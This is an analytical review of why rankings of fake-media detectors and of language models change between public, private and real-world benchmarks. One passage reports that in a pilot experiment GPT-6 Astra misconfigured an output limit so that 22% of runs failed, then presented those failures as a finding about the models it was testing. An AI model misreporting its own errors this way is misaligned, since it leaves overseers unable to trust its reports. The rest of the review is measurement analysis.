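*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced RA-Bench, which starts from 1,830 real clips of events such as wars, storms and accidents. A language model describes each clip, and nine video generators each continue the scene from that description and the clip's first frame. This imitates a plausible kind of misinformation, in which someone takes a real news picture and invents what happened next.

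The design also removes some shortcuts. A real clip and its fake counterparts show the same scene, so a detector can't succeed by telling news footage from other subjects. Liang and colleagues saved every clip with the same video codec, removed the sound and varied the length of the generated clips. But they kept each generator's own resolution and frame rate, so a detector could still use these to spot fakes. Some companies' safety filters blocked certain scenes, which left 16,056 generated clips.

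Seven conventional detectors had AUCs between 67.6% and 98.6% on public data but performed close to chance on RA-Bench, where their average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3% depending on the generator. Six of the seven had public scores on the same set of clips, so their rankings are comparable. The table also includes their average on the public benchmark's closed-source generators (those whose developers had not released the model).

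| Detector | Public AUC, one generator (%) | Public AUC, closed-source generators (%) | RA-Bench mean AUC (%) | RA-Bench range (%) | Public rank (one generator) | RA-Bench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens | 92.9 | 85.0 | 61.1 | 48.1–69.6 | 1 | 1 |
| UnivFD | 89.9 | 65.3 | 40.7 | 32.7–51.2 | 2 | 6 |
| DeCoF | 81.5 | 72.9 | 60.9 | 55.2–72.1 | 3 | 2 |
| CNNSpot | 81.4 | 70.6 | 44.4 | 31.9–64.0 | 4 | 4 |
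| D3 | 77.7 | 76.6 | 43.5 | 24.4–58.0 | 5 | 5 |
| NPR | 67.6 | 52.4 | 52.2 | 44.3–58.6 | 6 | 3 |

Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.26, and six of the 15 pairs of detectors changed places. The top detector also depended on the generator. ForgeLens and DeCoF each came first on four generators, and ReStraV, the seventh detector, came first on Kling.

UnivFD's AUC of 32.7% on the generator Wan2.2 means it gave the real clip the higher suspicion score in about two thirds of random pairs of one real and one generated clip. It was responding to a difference between them, but in the wrong direction. The AUC was below 50% in 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator. If UnivFD's scores were reversed on every generator, its mean AUC would be 59.3%, almost level with the leaders. But nobody could have known to reverse them without labelled clips from the new generators.

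Six detectors are too few to establish a new order, since rho would need to reach about 0.89 to be significant. ForgeLens's lead over DeCoF, 61.1% to 60.9%, is nearly a tie, and RA-Bench is only weak evidence that NPR deserves third place. There is good evidence, however, that UnivFD's second place on the public clips did not carry over. UnivFD led NPR by 22 points on those clips and trailed it by 11.5 points on RA-Bench. With 1,830 real clips and as many generated ones, chance moves an AUC near 50% by about 1 point. The true margin of error is wider because the real clips come from only 338 source videos, but it could hardly account for a swing of 34 points. Liang and colleagues also made new clips with two other random seeds for four of the generators, and the pattern of scores barely changed.

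### One column of a public benchmark

The public scores come from AIGVDBench, a benchmark of 31 video generators that Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*. They trained every detector on clips from one generator, Open-Sora, and tested it on all 31. Liang and colleagues took their public ranking from a single column, the results for an early version of the generator LTX. RA-Bench includes a newer version of LTX, and the detector rankings correlate with a rho of only 0.31 even between these two versions of one generator, although the footage also changed.

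UnivFD's fall would have been less surprising if the public ranking had been the average on closed-source generators, where it was already fifth of the six detectors. Using that average raises rho from 0.26 to 0.43. D3 may also be two different methods with the same name, because Ma and colleagues list it as an image detector and Liang and colleagues as a detector of changes over time. Without D3, the correlations are 0.30 for the LTX column and 0.70 for the closed-source average. Five detectors are too few for a precise figure, but the choice of public ranking clearly matters.

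AIGVDBench is a useful counterexample because it covers many more detectors. Ma and colleagues report average AUCs for 22 detectors on open-source and closed-source generators, and the two rankings have a rank correlation (rho) of 0.80. New generators alone evidently don't have to change the order much. Agreement was easier here because all 22 detectors had trained on the same clips, the videos went through the same processing, and the scores ranged widely, from 52% to 94% on the closed-source generators.

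Even so, the top of the list changed. The better version of ForgeLens fell from first to fourth, and Effort rose from third to first. UnivFD fell from fourth to 13th. TimeSformer, a general video classifier not built to detect fakes, rose from 11th to third. *VAE Rhythm* (2026) also found TimeSformer to be the strongest rival to its own detector on newer closed-source generators.

Liang and colleagues tested the released version of each method on RA-Bench. These versions may not have been trained on the same clips as the versions tested in AIGVDBench, so part of the change in ranking could come from differences in training rather than from the new videos.

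### Fakes that circulated with news stories

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects images that people had already encountered online. Language models regularly search news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media posts for candidates. Human reviewers accept an image as fake only if there is evidence about that specific image, such as a statement from its creator, the original photograph or a published investigation. The benchmark has 600 generated or edited images and 638 photographs of similar subjects.

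Yu and colleagues did not use a detector to choose the images, so the ranking avoids the bias of selecting items that a model has failed. But the collection favours fakes that somebody was able to trace, and more than half of the photographs come from two news websites. If those sites process pictures in a distinctive way, the processing could help some detectors and mislead others.

Yu and colleagues tested ten visual detectors, which judge an image only from its pixels, and compared each detector's balanced accuracy with its average on eight other benchmarks. The last column gives AUC.

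| Detector | Mean of eight benchmarks (%) | WildAIGC-Bench (%) | Old rank | New rank | WildAIGC-Bench AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0 | 60.6 | 1 | 4 | 56.6 |
| PE-336 | 92.3 | 55.9 | 2 | 6 | 52.1 |
| OmniAID | 90.9 | 62.5 | 3 | 3 | 72.1 |
| B-Free | 86.9 | 66.6 | 4 | 1 | 74.7 |
| DDA | 85.1 | 64.6 | 5 | 2 | 69.3 |
| PGC | 76.2 | 50.5 | 6 | 10 | 46.3 |
| CO-SPY | 71.1 | 53.5 | 7 | 9 | 53.8 |
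| AIDE | 69.8 | 54.5 | 8 | 7 | 59.9 |
| DRCT | 69.0 | 57.8 | 9 | 5 | 66.0 |
| Effort | 58.9 | 53.7 | 10 | 8 | 57.4 |

From top to bottom, the squared changes in rank are 9, 16, 0, 9, 9, 16, 4, 1, 16 and 4, which sum to 84. Spearman's rho is therefore

1 − (6 × 84)/(10 × 99) = 0.49.

Of the 45 pairs of detectors, 17 changed order, so Kendall's tau is (28 − 17)/45 = 0.24. Spearman's rho is below the 0.65 needed for significance with ten detectors, so these results don't establish that the old ranking had any predictive value.

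The new order is also uncertain, especially in the lower half. Yu and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole source pages. The intervals for AIDE, Effort and CO-SPY overlap almost completely, and CO-SPY's includes 50%. But PE-518 and B-Free, near the top, clearly changed places. PE-518 led B-Free by 8 points on the other benchmarks and trailed it by 6 on WildAIGC-Bench, where PE-518's interval runs from 58.4% to 62.7% and B-Free's from 64.2% to 69.1%.

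### What the detectors had trained on

PE-518 and PE-336 are baselines that Yu and colleagues built. Both start from Perception Encoder, a large general-purpose image model, and differ only in the size of the images they take in. Their training data included the training portion of WildRF, one of the eight benchmarks in the old average, so PE-518's score of 99.4% on WildRF's test images isn't evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar source.

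This overlap explains only a little of PE-518's lead. Without WildRF, its average drops from 95.0% to 94.4%, and it still ranks first. A broader similarity between its training data and the other benchmarks may also have helped. It also trained on two other large collections of fakes, one from social media, and the eight benchmarks contain many images from social platforms and AI-art communities. Images made to show off a generator can differ in many ways from images meant to pass as press photographs.

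B-Free and DDA, which rose to first and second, were both trained on real and generated images matched in content and processing, to stop them from learning shortcuts such as file compression. This may be why they lost less on unfamiliar images, but two detectors aren't enough to establish it. OmniAID held third place, and all three still missed more than 60% of the fakes.

Effort's rankings show how much training data can matter. The detector came first on AIGVDBench's closed-source video generators after training on Open-Sora clips. Yu and colleagues used a version trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, and it came last on the eight benchmarks and eighth on WildAIGC-Bench. The tasks differ, so training isn't the only possible reason, but two leaderboards can use the same name for detectors that have learned quite different things.

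### The simple classifier that beat the specialists

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) built a simple detector from DINOv3, an image model trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled web images. They left the model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the model's output features and applies a cutoff. The training images came from GenImage, and all the fakes were made by one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

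This classifier averaged 94.0% on four sets of images from social media and AI-art communities, including Chameleon and WildRF. DDA, the best specialised detector, averaged 85.0%, and the other ten scored between 52% and 64%. Similar classifiers built on two other recent image models, Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2, reached 89.9% and 84.2%.

The 18 methods that Zhou and colleagues tested on both GenImage and these four sets ranked in a broadly similar order (rho is about 0.77), with DINOv3 first on each. But GenImage scores were a poor guide to how badly some detectors would do on the four sets. OMAT was second on GenImage with 94.6% and averaged 63.6% on the four sets, while DDA went from 89.0% to 85.0%.

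*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later compared 11 trained detectors on 24 test sets. Zhou and colleagues' simple classifier was again the best of them, with a mean AUC of 94.0%. The approach's success therefore doesn't depend only on the four sets in the original study or on its authors' own tests.

It is less clear why DINOv3 works. Recent image models were trained on images from a web that already contained many AI-generated pictures. If DINOv3 had seen the test images themselves, its score would partly reflect contamination. If it had seen only other generated pictures, it might have learned what such pictures tend to look like, which is useful for detection. How well it would do on new fakes depends partly on which of these happened.

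Zhou and colleagues' main evidence for the role of pretraining comes from comparing two versions of DINOv3. A linear classifier detected 89.5% of Chameleon's fakes when it used the version pretrained on web images, but 12.1% when it used the version pretrained only on satellite images. They conclude that detection depends on having generated images in the pretraining data. But the satellite data also lacked ordinary photographs of people, rooms and animals, so that version's features may have been poor for judging any such picture. A better comparison would use a version pretrained on web images with the generated ones removed.

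Their 2025 study had tested for contamination more directly. It combined Midjourney images posted after the models' training data ended with private photographs of a campus, so none of the models could have been trained on the test images. DINOv3's classifier still scored 94.5%, which is strong evidence that its success didn't come from memorising test images. However, DINOv3's training data could have included earlier Midjourney images, and the test can't separate the effect of those images from that of generally better features.

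Most of the other recent models did much worse. The Perception Encoder classifier, for example, fell to 68.1%, mainly because it labelled unfamiliar photographs as generated. It correctly classified 91.7% of the new fakes but only 44.4% of the private photographs. Zhou and colleagues attributed the drop to the classifier's reliance on images it had seen, but that doesn't quite fit the errors, because a classifier that depended on having seen the fakes should have missed more of the new ones.

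Xu and colleagues found further evidence that some models already have a concept of AI-generated images. They scored each picture by whether the model's representation of it was closer to that of the phrase "an AI-generated image" or "a real image". This gave a mean AUC of 95.7% with Perception Encoder, without any training on fakes, but only 55.7% with CLIP, a model from 2021. With the newer models, however, real paintings, screenshots and computer graphics scored as much more "AI-generated" than real photographs did. These detectors could therefore rank differently on a test set with many real illustrations than on one with only photographs.

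The simple classifiers have not been tested on WildAIGC-Bench. The most similar detector to the DINOv3 classifier on that benchmark is OmniAID, which also uses DINOv3 but is more elaborate, and it scored 62.5%. PE-518 uses Perception Encoder, but Yu and colleagues adjusted the whole model during training. Zhou and colleagues had found that even limited adjustment could lower scores, and one version of Perception Encoder dropped from 95.9% to 63.5% on Chameleon. PE-518 still scored 90.9% on Chameleon, so adjustment alone is unlikely to explain its fall on WildAIGC-Bench.

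### How a generator's settings change the order

In RA-Bench, Liang and colleagues separated the effect of the generator from the effect of how people use it. They had Wan2.2 produce clips of the same scenes from text alone, from text and the real first frame, and from text with both the first and last frames. The average AUC of the seven conventional detectors was 33.4% with text alone, 50.9% with the first frame and 44.6% with both frames. ForgeLens scored 24.2%, 60.0% and 44.8% in those settings, while DeCoF stayed between 62% and 69%. ForgeLens was therefore nearly level with DeCoF when Wan2.2 was given only the first frame with the text, but more than 20 points behind in the other two settings.

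An AUC of 33.4% is well below chance, which means the detectors tended to give real footage higher suspicion scores than generated clips. Poor image quality is a plausible cause, since phone videos of a disaster are often noisy or blurred. Among clips from the same generator, those with better image quality tended to receive lower suspicion scores. Nobody has shown that poor image quality caused the reversal, but it would explain why several detectors recognised fakes more easily when the generator started from a real, imperfect frame.

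Skyra, a language model fine-tuned to detect generated video, relied on clip length as a shortcut. It receives 16 frames with their timestamps, and in its training data a final timestamp of exactly five seconds was associated with whether a clip was labelled real or generated. One of Skyra's two versions recognised 33.8% of the Wan2.2 clips as generated when their lengths varied, but 96.4% when every clip lasted about five seconds. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the images unchanged, Skyra's average balanced accuracy on RA-Bench fell from 68.5% to 54.4%.

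The shortcut changed which model led. With times, both versions of Skyra beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model that scored 63.4% when asked for a simple verdict. When frame numbers replaced the times, both scored more than 8 points below it.

### Resharing and cropping

Liang and colleagues imitated the reposting of videos by converting both real and generated clips twice, halving their width and height, reducing the frame rate to eight frames a second and adding a news-style badge. The seven conventional detectors' rankings before and after these changes were almost uncorrelated (rho = 0.07). ForgeLens fell from 61.6% to 35.6%, while DeCoF rose from 59.9% to 62.3%.

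This test used only 150 real clips and their generated counterparts, so DeCoF's small rise could be chance, but ForgeLens's fall is too large for that. Fine-tuned language models labelled nearly everything real after the changes, and the average share of fakes they recognised fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. The badge had nothing to do with the scene, but adding it to the converted clips was enough to cut that share from 29.9% to 14.0%.

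Real platforms can have similar effects on images. Zhou and colleagues tested detectors on RRDataset, which includes images that had passed through social apps. The detector NPR recognised 74.9% of the original fakes but only 0.2% after they had gone through an app. CNNSpot fell from 18.9% to 6.5%, which moved it from far behind NPR to slightly ahead. The DINOv3 classifier fell from 93.0% to 71.2% and kept a large lead.

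Resharing alone doesn't explain the results on WildAIGC-Bench. PE-518 scored 90.7% on RRDataset and 91.3% on a set of images from several social platforms, but 60.6% on the circulating fakes. If compression and resizing were the main problem, it should have scored poorly on the first two sets too.

The area around an image also affects how detectors rank. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues kept both the original post or collage and a crop showing only the disputed picture. Cropping raised the share of these fakes that AIDE detected from 11.9% to 34.9%, which moved it from eighth to second among the ten visual detectors. PGC's share fell slightly. A company that automatically crops screenshots before checking them might therefore prefer a different detector from a company that doesn't.

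### Small edits to real photographs

WildAIGC-Bench includes fakes in which most of the image is genuine. In one, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to suggest that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 detectors and multimodal models that Yu and colleagues tested both classified the original as real and classified the edited version as fake.

Yu and colleagues found the original photographs for 20 edited images. In 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 systems accepted both versions as real. PE-518 got none of the 20 pairs right and gave the edited version a higher score in only nine. DDA got five right and gave the edited version a higher score in 14. These results are consistent with edits contributing to PE-518's fall, but with only 20 pairs, the difference between the two detectors could easily be chance. Many fully generated scenes also fooled most of the systems,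 so edits can't be the only cause.

Zhou and colleagues found a clearer reversal on images in which an AI tool had repainted one region. Effort flagged 77% to 80% of these images, while the DINOv3 classifier flagged 45% to 61%. DINOv3 had been nearly 40 points ahead on the four sets of mostly generated images. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the classifier loses local traces because it combines the features of the whole image. But this test contained only edited images, and Effort often labels real photographs as generated. On WildRF, it accepted only 17.9% of real photographs as real. Part of its apparent advantage on edited images may therefore come from a tendency to flag most images, whether or not they are real.

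### Does the threshold explain it?

The visual detectors on WildAIGC-Bench recognised only 16% to 38% of the fakes at a threshold of 0.5, so lowering the threshold might seem to solve the problem.

The AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, rule this out as the main explanation. All ten detectors had a lower AUC on WildAIGC-Bench than on the other benchmarks, by 7 to 45 points. The rankings by AUC also agree less than those by balanced accuracy, with a rho of about 0 compared with 0.49. The two Perception Encoder baselines account for most of the disagreement. Without them, rho is 0.57.

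PE-518 shows why balanced accuracy and AUC can rank a detector differently. At its threshold, it wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the photographs and recognised 22.8% of the fakes, which put it fourth by balanced accuracy, but its AUC of 56.6% put it seventh. The fakes it caught scored higher than nearly all the photographs, but many of the others scored lower than ordinary photographs. The detector could still be useful to a newsroom that wants few false alarms, but lowering the threshold enough to catch most fakes would also flag many photographs.

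For some language models, the threshold matters a lot. On RA-Bench, GPT-5.5 called nearly every clip real when asked for a verdict, and its average balanced accuracy of about 52% was the lowest of five general-purpose models. When Liang and colleagues asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 instead, GPT-5.5 was second best at separating real clips from generated ones, with an AUC of 62.1% against Gemini 3.1 Pro's 63.6%.

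### Clues outside the picture

General-purpose language models that accept images did better than the visual detectors on WildAIGC-Bench. The eight that Yu and colleagues tested averaged 73.1%, compared with 58.0% for the ten visual detectors, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 79.2%. Some of their advantage came from knowledge about the world, which a detector that looks only for traces of generation lacks. For example, Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the 2025 wildfires.

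Captions and watermarks also helped the general-purpose models. On the 126 images with both a full and a cropped version, these models recognised 12.8 percentage points fewer of the fakes on average after cropping, while visual detectors recognised 5 points more. The loss was 44.8 points on the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claimed event. The gap between the two kinds of system therefore depends partly on whether users submit a whole post or only the picture.

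The language models may also have benefited from prior exposure, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Many of these fakes had appeared in published fact-checks before the test, so a model's training data may have included a fact-check of a particular image. Comparing the models on fakes published before and after their training data ended would help to separate recall from the ability to judge a new image.

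## How far do language-model leaderboards hold on private and harder tests?

In the ImageNet era, competitors on a benchmark trained on the same images, so a higher score usually meant a better design. Language-model benchmarks often supply only the test questions, and developers choose their own training data. Hardt pointed out that a worse model may therefore score higher because it was better prepared. The same model also appears on dozens of leaderboards, on tasks from arithmetic to office work, and its developer can prepare it more for some than others.

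The new problems in GSM1k exposed some contamination, the crudest form of preparation. But developers can also raise a model's score without using any test items, by training it on many questions with the same type, format and kind of marking. Researchers call this "training on the test task". *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out that it is hard to detect and that benchmark rules often don't forbid it. Keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent it if developers know roughly what the questions look like.

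### Giving every model the same practice

Zhang and colleagues' train-before-test method is meant to remove this advantage. They tried it with 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks that came with their own training questions. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all. Each copy was trained for five passes through the benchmark's training data, and they tested the version that did best on separate validation questions.

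They then compared the rankings from different benchmarks. The table gives the average Kendall's tau.

| Rankings compared | Models as released | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| The two math benchmarks | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Language understanding and natural science | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| MRPC (spotting paraphrases) and all the others | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Predicting ordinary text and all the benchmarks | 0.47 | 0.73 |

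When the models were tested as released, two benchmarks ranked about a quarter of the pairs of models in opposite orders. After the models were all given the same training, that share fell to about 13%. Agreement rose for 95% of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Some individual rankings changed a lot. On a set of trivia questions called NQ-Open, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 ranked 50th as released, while a version of GPT-2 about a tenth of its size ranked 36th. After both models received the same training, Qwen1.5 rose to 16th and GPT-2 fell to 48th. Qwen1.5 could evidently learn the task but had not been prepared for it before this training.

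The models ranged from 70 million to about 14 billion parameters, so their order depends heavily on size, which makes it easier for rankings to agree. A single factor that tracked the computing power used in training accounted for 69% of the variation in scores before the common training and 85% after it. Rankings of leading models of similar size might agree less. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which the training did not work properly, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve.

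The method also requires a training set, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to the model's parameters, which the developers of closed models don't release. Even where the method works, it may not measure what a buyer needs to know. A company that plans to train a model further wants to know how good it can become, but a company that will use the model as sold benefits from any training it has already had on similar tasks.

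### Why developers keep tuning

Chen and colleagues model a leaderboard as a game. The designer first announces how much training, Δ, every model will get before the test, which is zero on an ordinary leaderboard. Each developer i then chooses how much extra effort, eᵢ, to spend on tuning for the benchmark. A model with underlying capability θᵢ scores v(θᵢ, Δ + eᵢ), and its developer's payoff is

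Uᵢ = R(rank) − c(eᵢ),

the reward for the model's rank minus the cost of the tuning. The game is at a Nash equilibrium if no developer could gain by changing only its own effort.

Suppose two models would score 70 and 69 without tuning. Developers can add whole points by tuning, and each point takes 1 unit of effort. First place is worth 10 units, second place is worth nothing, and the model that started with 70 wins ties. If neither developer has tuned yet, the weaker model's developer can add 2 points and take first place for a net gain of 8. The rival then adds 1 point and wins the tie, so the weaker model now needs 3 points, and so on. When first place would take the full 10 units, the developer who is behind does just as well by not tuning. The leader can then stop tuning too, which makes it worthwhile for the other to start again, so no pair of choices is stable.

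Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally create games like this, with no equilibrium. They also prove that when an equilibrium exists, the leaderboard ranks models by their underlying capability. Without one, the competition never settles, and a leaderboard may record any stage of it.

Giving every model the same training first can keep the better model ahead, because further training then yields smaller gains. Suppose that after this common training two models are still 1 point apart, but each further point takes 6 units of effort. The weaker model's developer would need 2 points to take first place, and those 12 units are more than first place is worth. Neither developer tunes, so the better model stays ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, enough common training always gives a unique equilibrium in which the models are ranked correctly.

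In a test of the idea on five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a developer would need at least 384,668 more steps to change the models' order after 3,000 steps of common training on one benchmark. But these models differ widely in size, and rivals at the top of a leaderboard are usually much more closely matched. If two models are nearly equal, overtaking can still take few extra steps after the common training. The theory also assumes that developers know how capable their rivals' models are, which real companies can only estimate.

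### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Besides tuning a model, a company can gain places by choosing which scores to publish. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the leaderboard ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model there and retract scores they didn't like. One company tested 27 versions before it made one public, and that version ranked second.

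Some of the benefit of testing 27 versions is luck. If all the versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Counting only votes cast after release would remove this luck from the public score.

Fresh votes would not remove the whole advantage, though. Suppose the versions also differ in how much Arena's users really like them, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The version with the best private score would then be about 14 points better than the average version, even on new votes. A developer that submits only one version can't select for this gain. If users preferred the selected version because its answers were more accurate, that would be useful elsewhere too, but a style that happens to please Arena's voters might not be.

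Access to data was also unequal. The two companies with the most data received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of everything collected on Arena, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, or about 0.36% each. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s experiments, training on a limited amount of extra Arena data improved results on ArenaHard by up to 112% in relative terms. ArenaHard's questions come from Arena's own users, so the experiment measures how much training on Arena data helps with Arena-style requests. The 112% figure is the largest improvement and doesn't indicate how many places a typical company gained on the leaderboard. Still, the result supports the paper's conclusion that developers were fitting models to Arena, and is consistent with the arms race in Chen and colleagues' theory.

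### Coding tests that accept wrong answers

Programming leaderboards can misjudge answers, even though they seem harder to game because a computer can run the code. On SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent has to fix a problem in a real software project, and the fix counts if it passes a set of tests. The project's programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a correct fix that works differently or accept a wrong one that fails only in cases they don't cover.

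In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. If a test demands a detail that appears only in the original fix, a model that remembers the fix from training can pass where a better programmer would fail.

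*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite fault, tests that are too lenient. In one task, a program has to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so it accepted 25 faulty fixes that would fail if the password were stored as a number.

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write stricter tests in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that could pass the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. Tests written this way may be too strict, so the team inspected all 500 tasks by hand. The new tests for 53 tasks required details of the original fix, so the researchers corrected those tests.

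Stricter tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests. The fixes came from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, whose scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The table shows the original top five.

| Agent | Original score (%) | Score with stricter tests (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 62.2 | 1 | 5 |
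| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 65.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 61.2 | 3 | 8 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 63.8 | 4 | 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 61.8 | 5 | 6 |

All 30 agents changed rank under the stricter tests, but even small changes in scores can move most of a leaderboard. An earlier project, UTBoost, strengthened the tests for only ten tasks and lowered scores by an average of 0.7 points, yet 24 of the 30 agents changed rank. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is more informative. It was 0.98 for UTBoost and 0.82 for the stricter tests, which left the order broadly similar but changed the top of the list.

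The change at the top is probably not due to chance alone. TRAE lost 83 tasks and live-SWE-agent lost 60. If they had no lost tasks in common, the standard error of this 23-task difference would be about 12, which puts the difference at 1.9 standard errors. Any overlap would reduce the standard error and raise that figure. But part of the fall was predictable, because the agent that ranks first on lenient tests is likely to have benefited from the leniency.

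A harder benchmark can have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent solved only 45.9% of all tasks, and scores on the sample fell by an average of 16.5 points. The drop would be smaller over the whole of Pro, because the sample included only tasks that at least one agent had solved. Paul found that models kept their ranking between Verified and Pro. But both benchmarks use the original programmers' tests, so an agent whose incomplete fixes pass such tests would gain on both.

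### An index built mostly on private tests

Companies that compare models can also stop publishing their test questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines several tests into a single index. In early September, it gave more weight to held-out test sets "to prevent gaming". Version 5, released on October 27, puts 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private.

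On version 4.3 of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, which was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, but Kimi's developer had not yet released the model's weights. The best models that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

The individual results only weakly support the idea that open-weight models had been tuned to public questions and that private questions exposed this. Artificial Analysis describes four tests as private, and together they carry 55% of the weight. They are the programming test FrontierCode 2.0, the office-work test AA-Briefcase, the knowledge test AA-Omniscience and a set of physics questions called CritPt. The remaining 5% of the private share must come from one of the two tests that carry 5% each. This leaves HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's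 Last Exam, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, outside the private share.

Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro did especially badly on these two. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 59%. HLE-Diamond carries 10% of the weight and Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, so together they account for

0.10 × 31 + 0.15 × 25 ≈ 6.9

of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also outside the private share, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among all the models, with 67%.

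The new index also widens some gaps between models. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the physics test's original 70 questions that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If one of those models answers ten more questions correctly than another, its lead is 14 percentage points on the full test and 25 on the remaining 40 questions. The wider gap for open-weight models may therefore come from harder questions and different subjects as much as from private data.

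A cleaner comparison would test the same models on public and private questions of the same kind. The new version of AA-Omniscience allows this comparison. Artificial Analysis published a subset of the questions, adjusted so that models perform about the same on the public and private ones. If a later model does much better on the public subset, contamination or tuning is a likely explanation.

The ranking at the top of the index also depends on the index's design. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, but it is 4 points ahead on FrontierCode 2.0 and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Artificial Analysis moved FrontierCode's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra would gain 1.2 points on Opus 5.5, which might put it first. Six models lead at least one of the nine tests. The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, affects scores even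 more. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs about ten times as much per task.

### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Private benchmarks still rely on test questions, but Epoch AI, the research group behind the combined index on which GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Claude Fable 5.1, also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Reviewers graded the results against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet.

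In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that this is a failure, because an editor would reject or send back every result. Models also tend to meet the easier requirements first. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

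In the next round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly tied on the index. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

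A gap of 17 points is large, but a few tasks can't measure it precisely. With 11 tasks, as in the first round, it would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the gap across tasks were below about 25 points. If Fable 5.1 were 50 points ahead on some tasks and 20 behind on others, its average lead would be much less certain. Epoch had also removed one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. This makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but it slightly lowers Fable 5.1's average relative to its rivals'.

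Other tests of professional work rank a different model first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, though they found it weak at software engineering. Epoch's tasks are mostly research, writing and graphics for a single organisation. Both rankings could be right, since a model that does well on one set of tasks may not do well on the other. The average scores don't show which set is more like a company's own work, so the company would have to find that out itself.

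### A simulated test that agreed with real cases

A ranking from a constructed test can carry over to real events. For *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) built a simulator of bank call centres from historical call records and used it to create 14 fictional banks. Language models forecast what would happen at each bank after changes such as cutting staff or introducing an AI voice agent. Every model forecast the effects of the same changes, so their forecasts were directly comparable.

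Siddiqui and Perera then gave 12 models information about 33 real changes, for example at government call centres and in software teams that had adopted AI coding tools. They ranked the models by how well their forecasts matched what had happened. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the ranking on the fictional banks. The simulated test picked the better forecaster in 89% of pairs of models, compared with 67% for ranking by price and 60% for the text leaderboard of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. LMArena measures which answers people prefer, so its ranking may still be good for that purpose.

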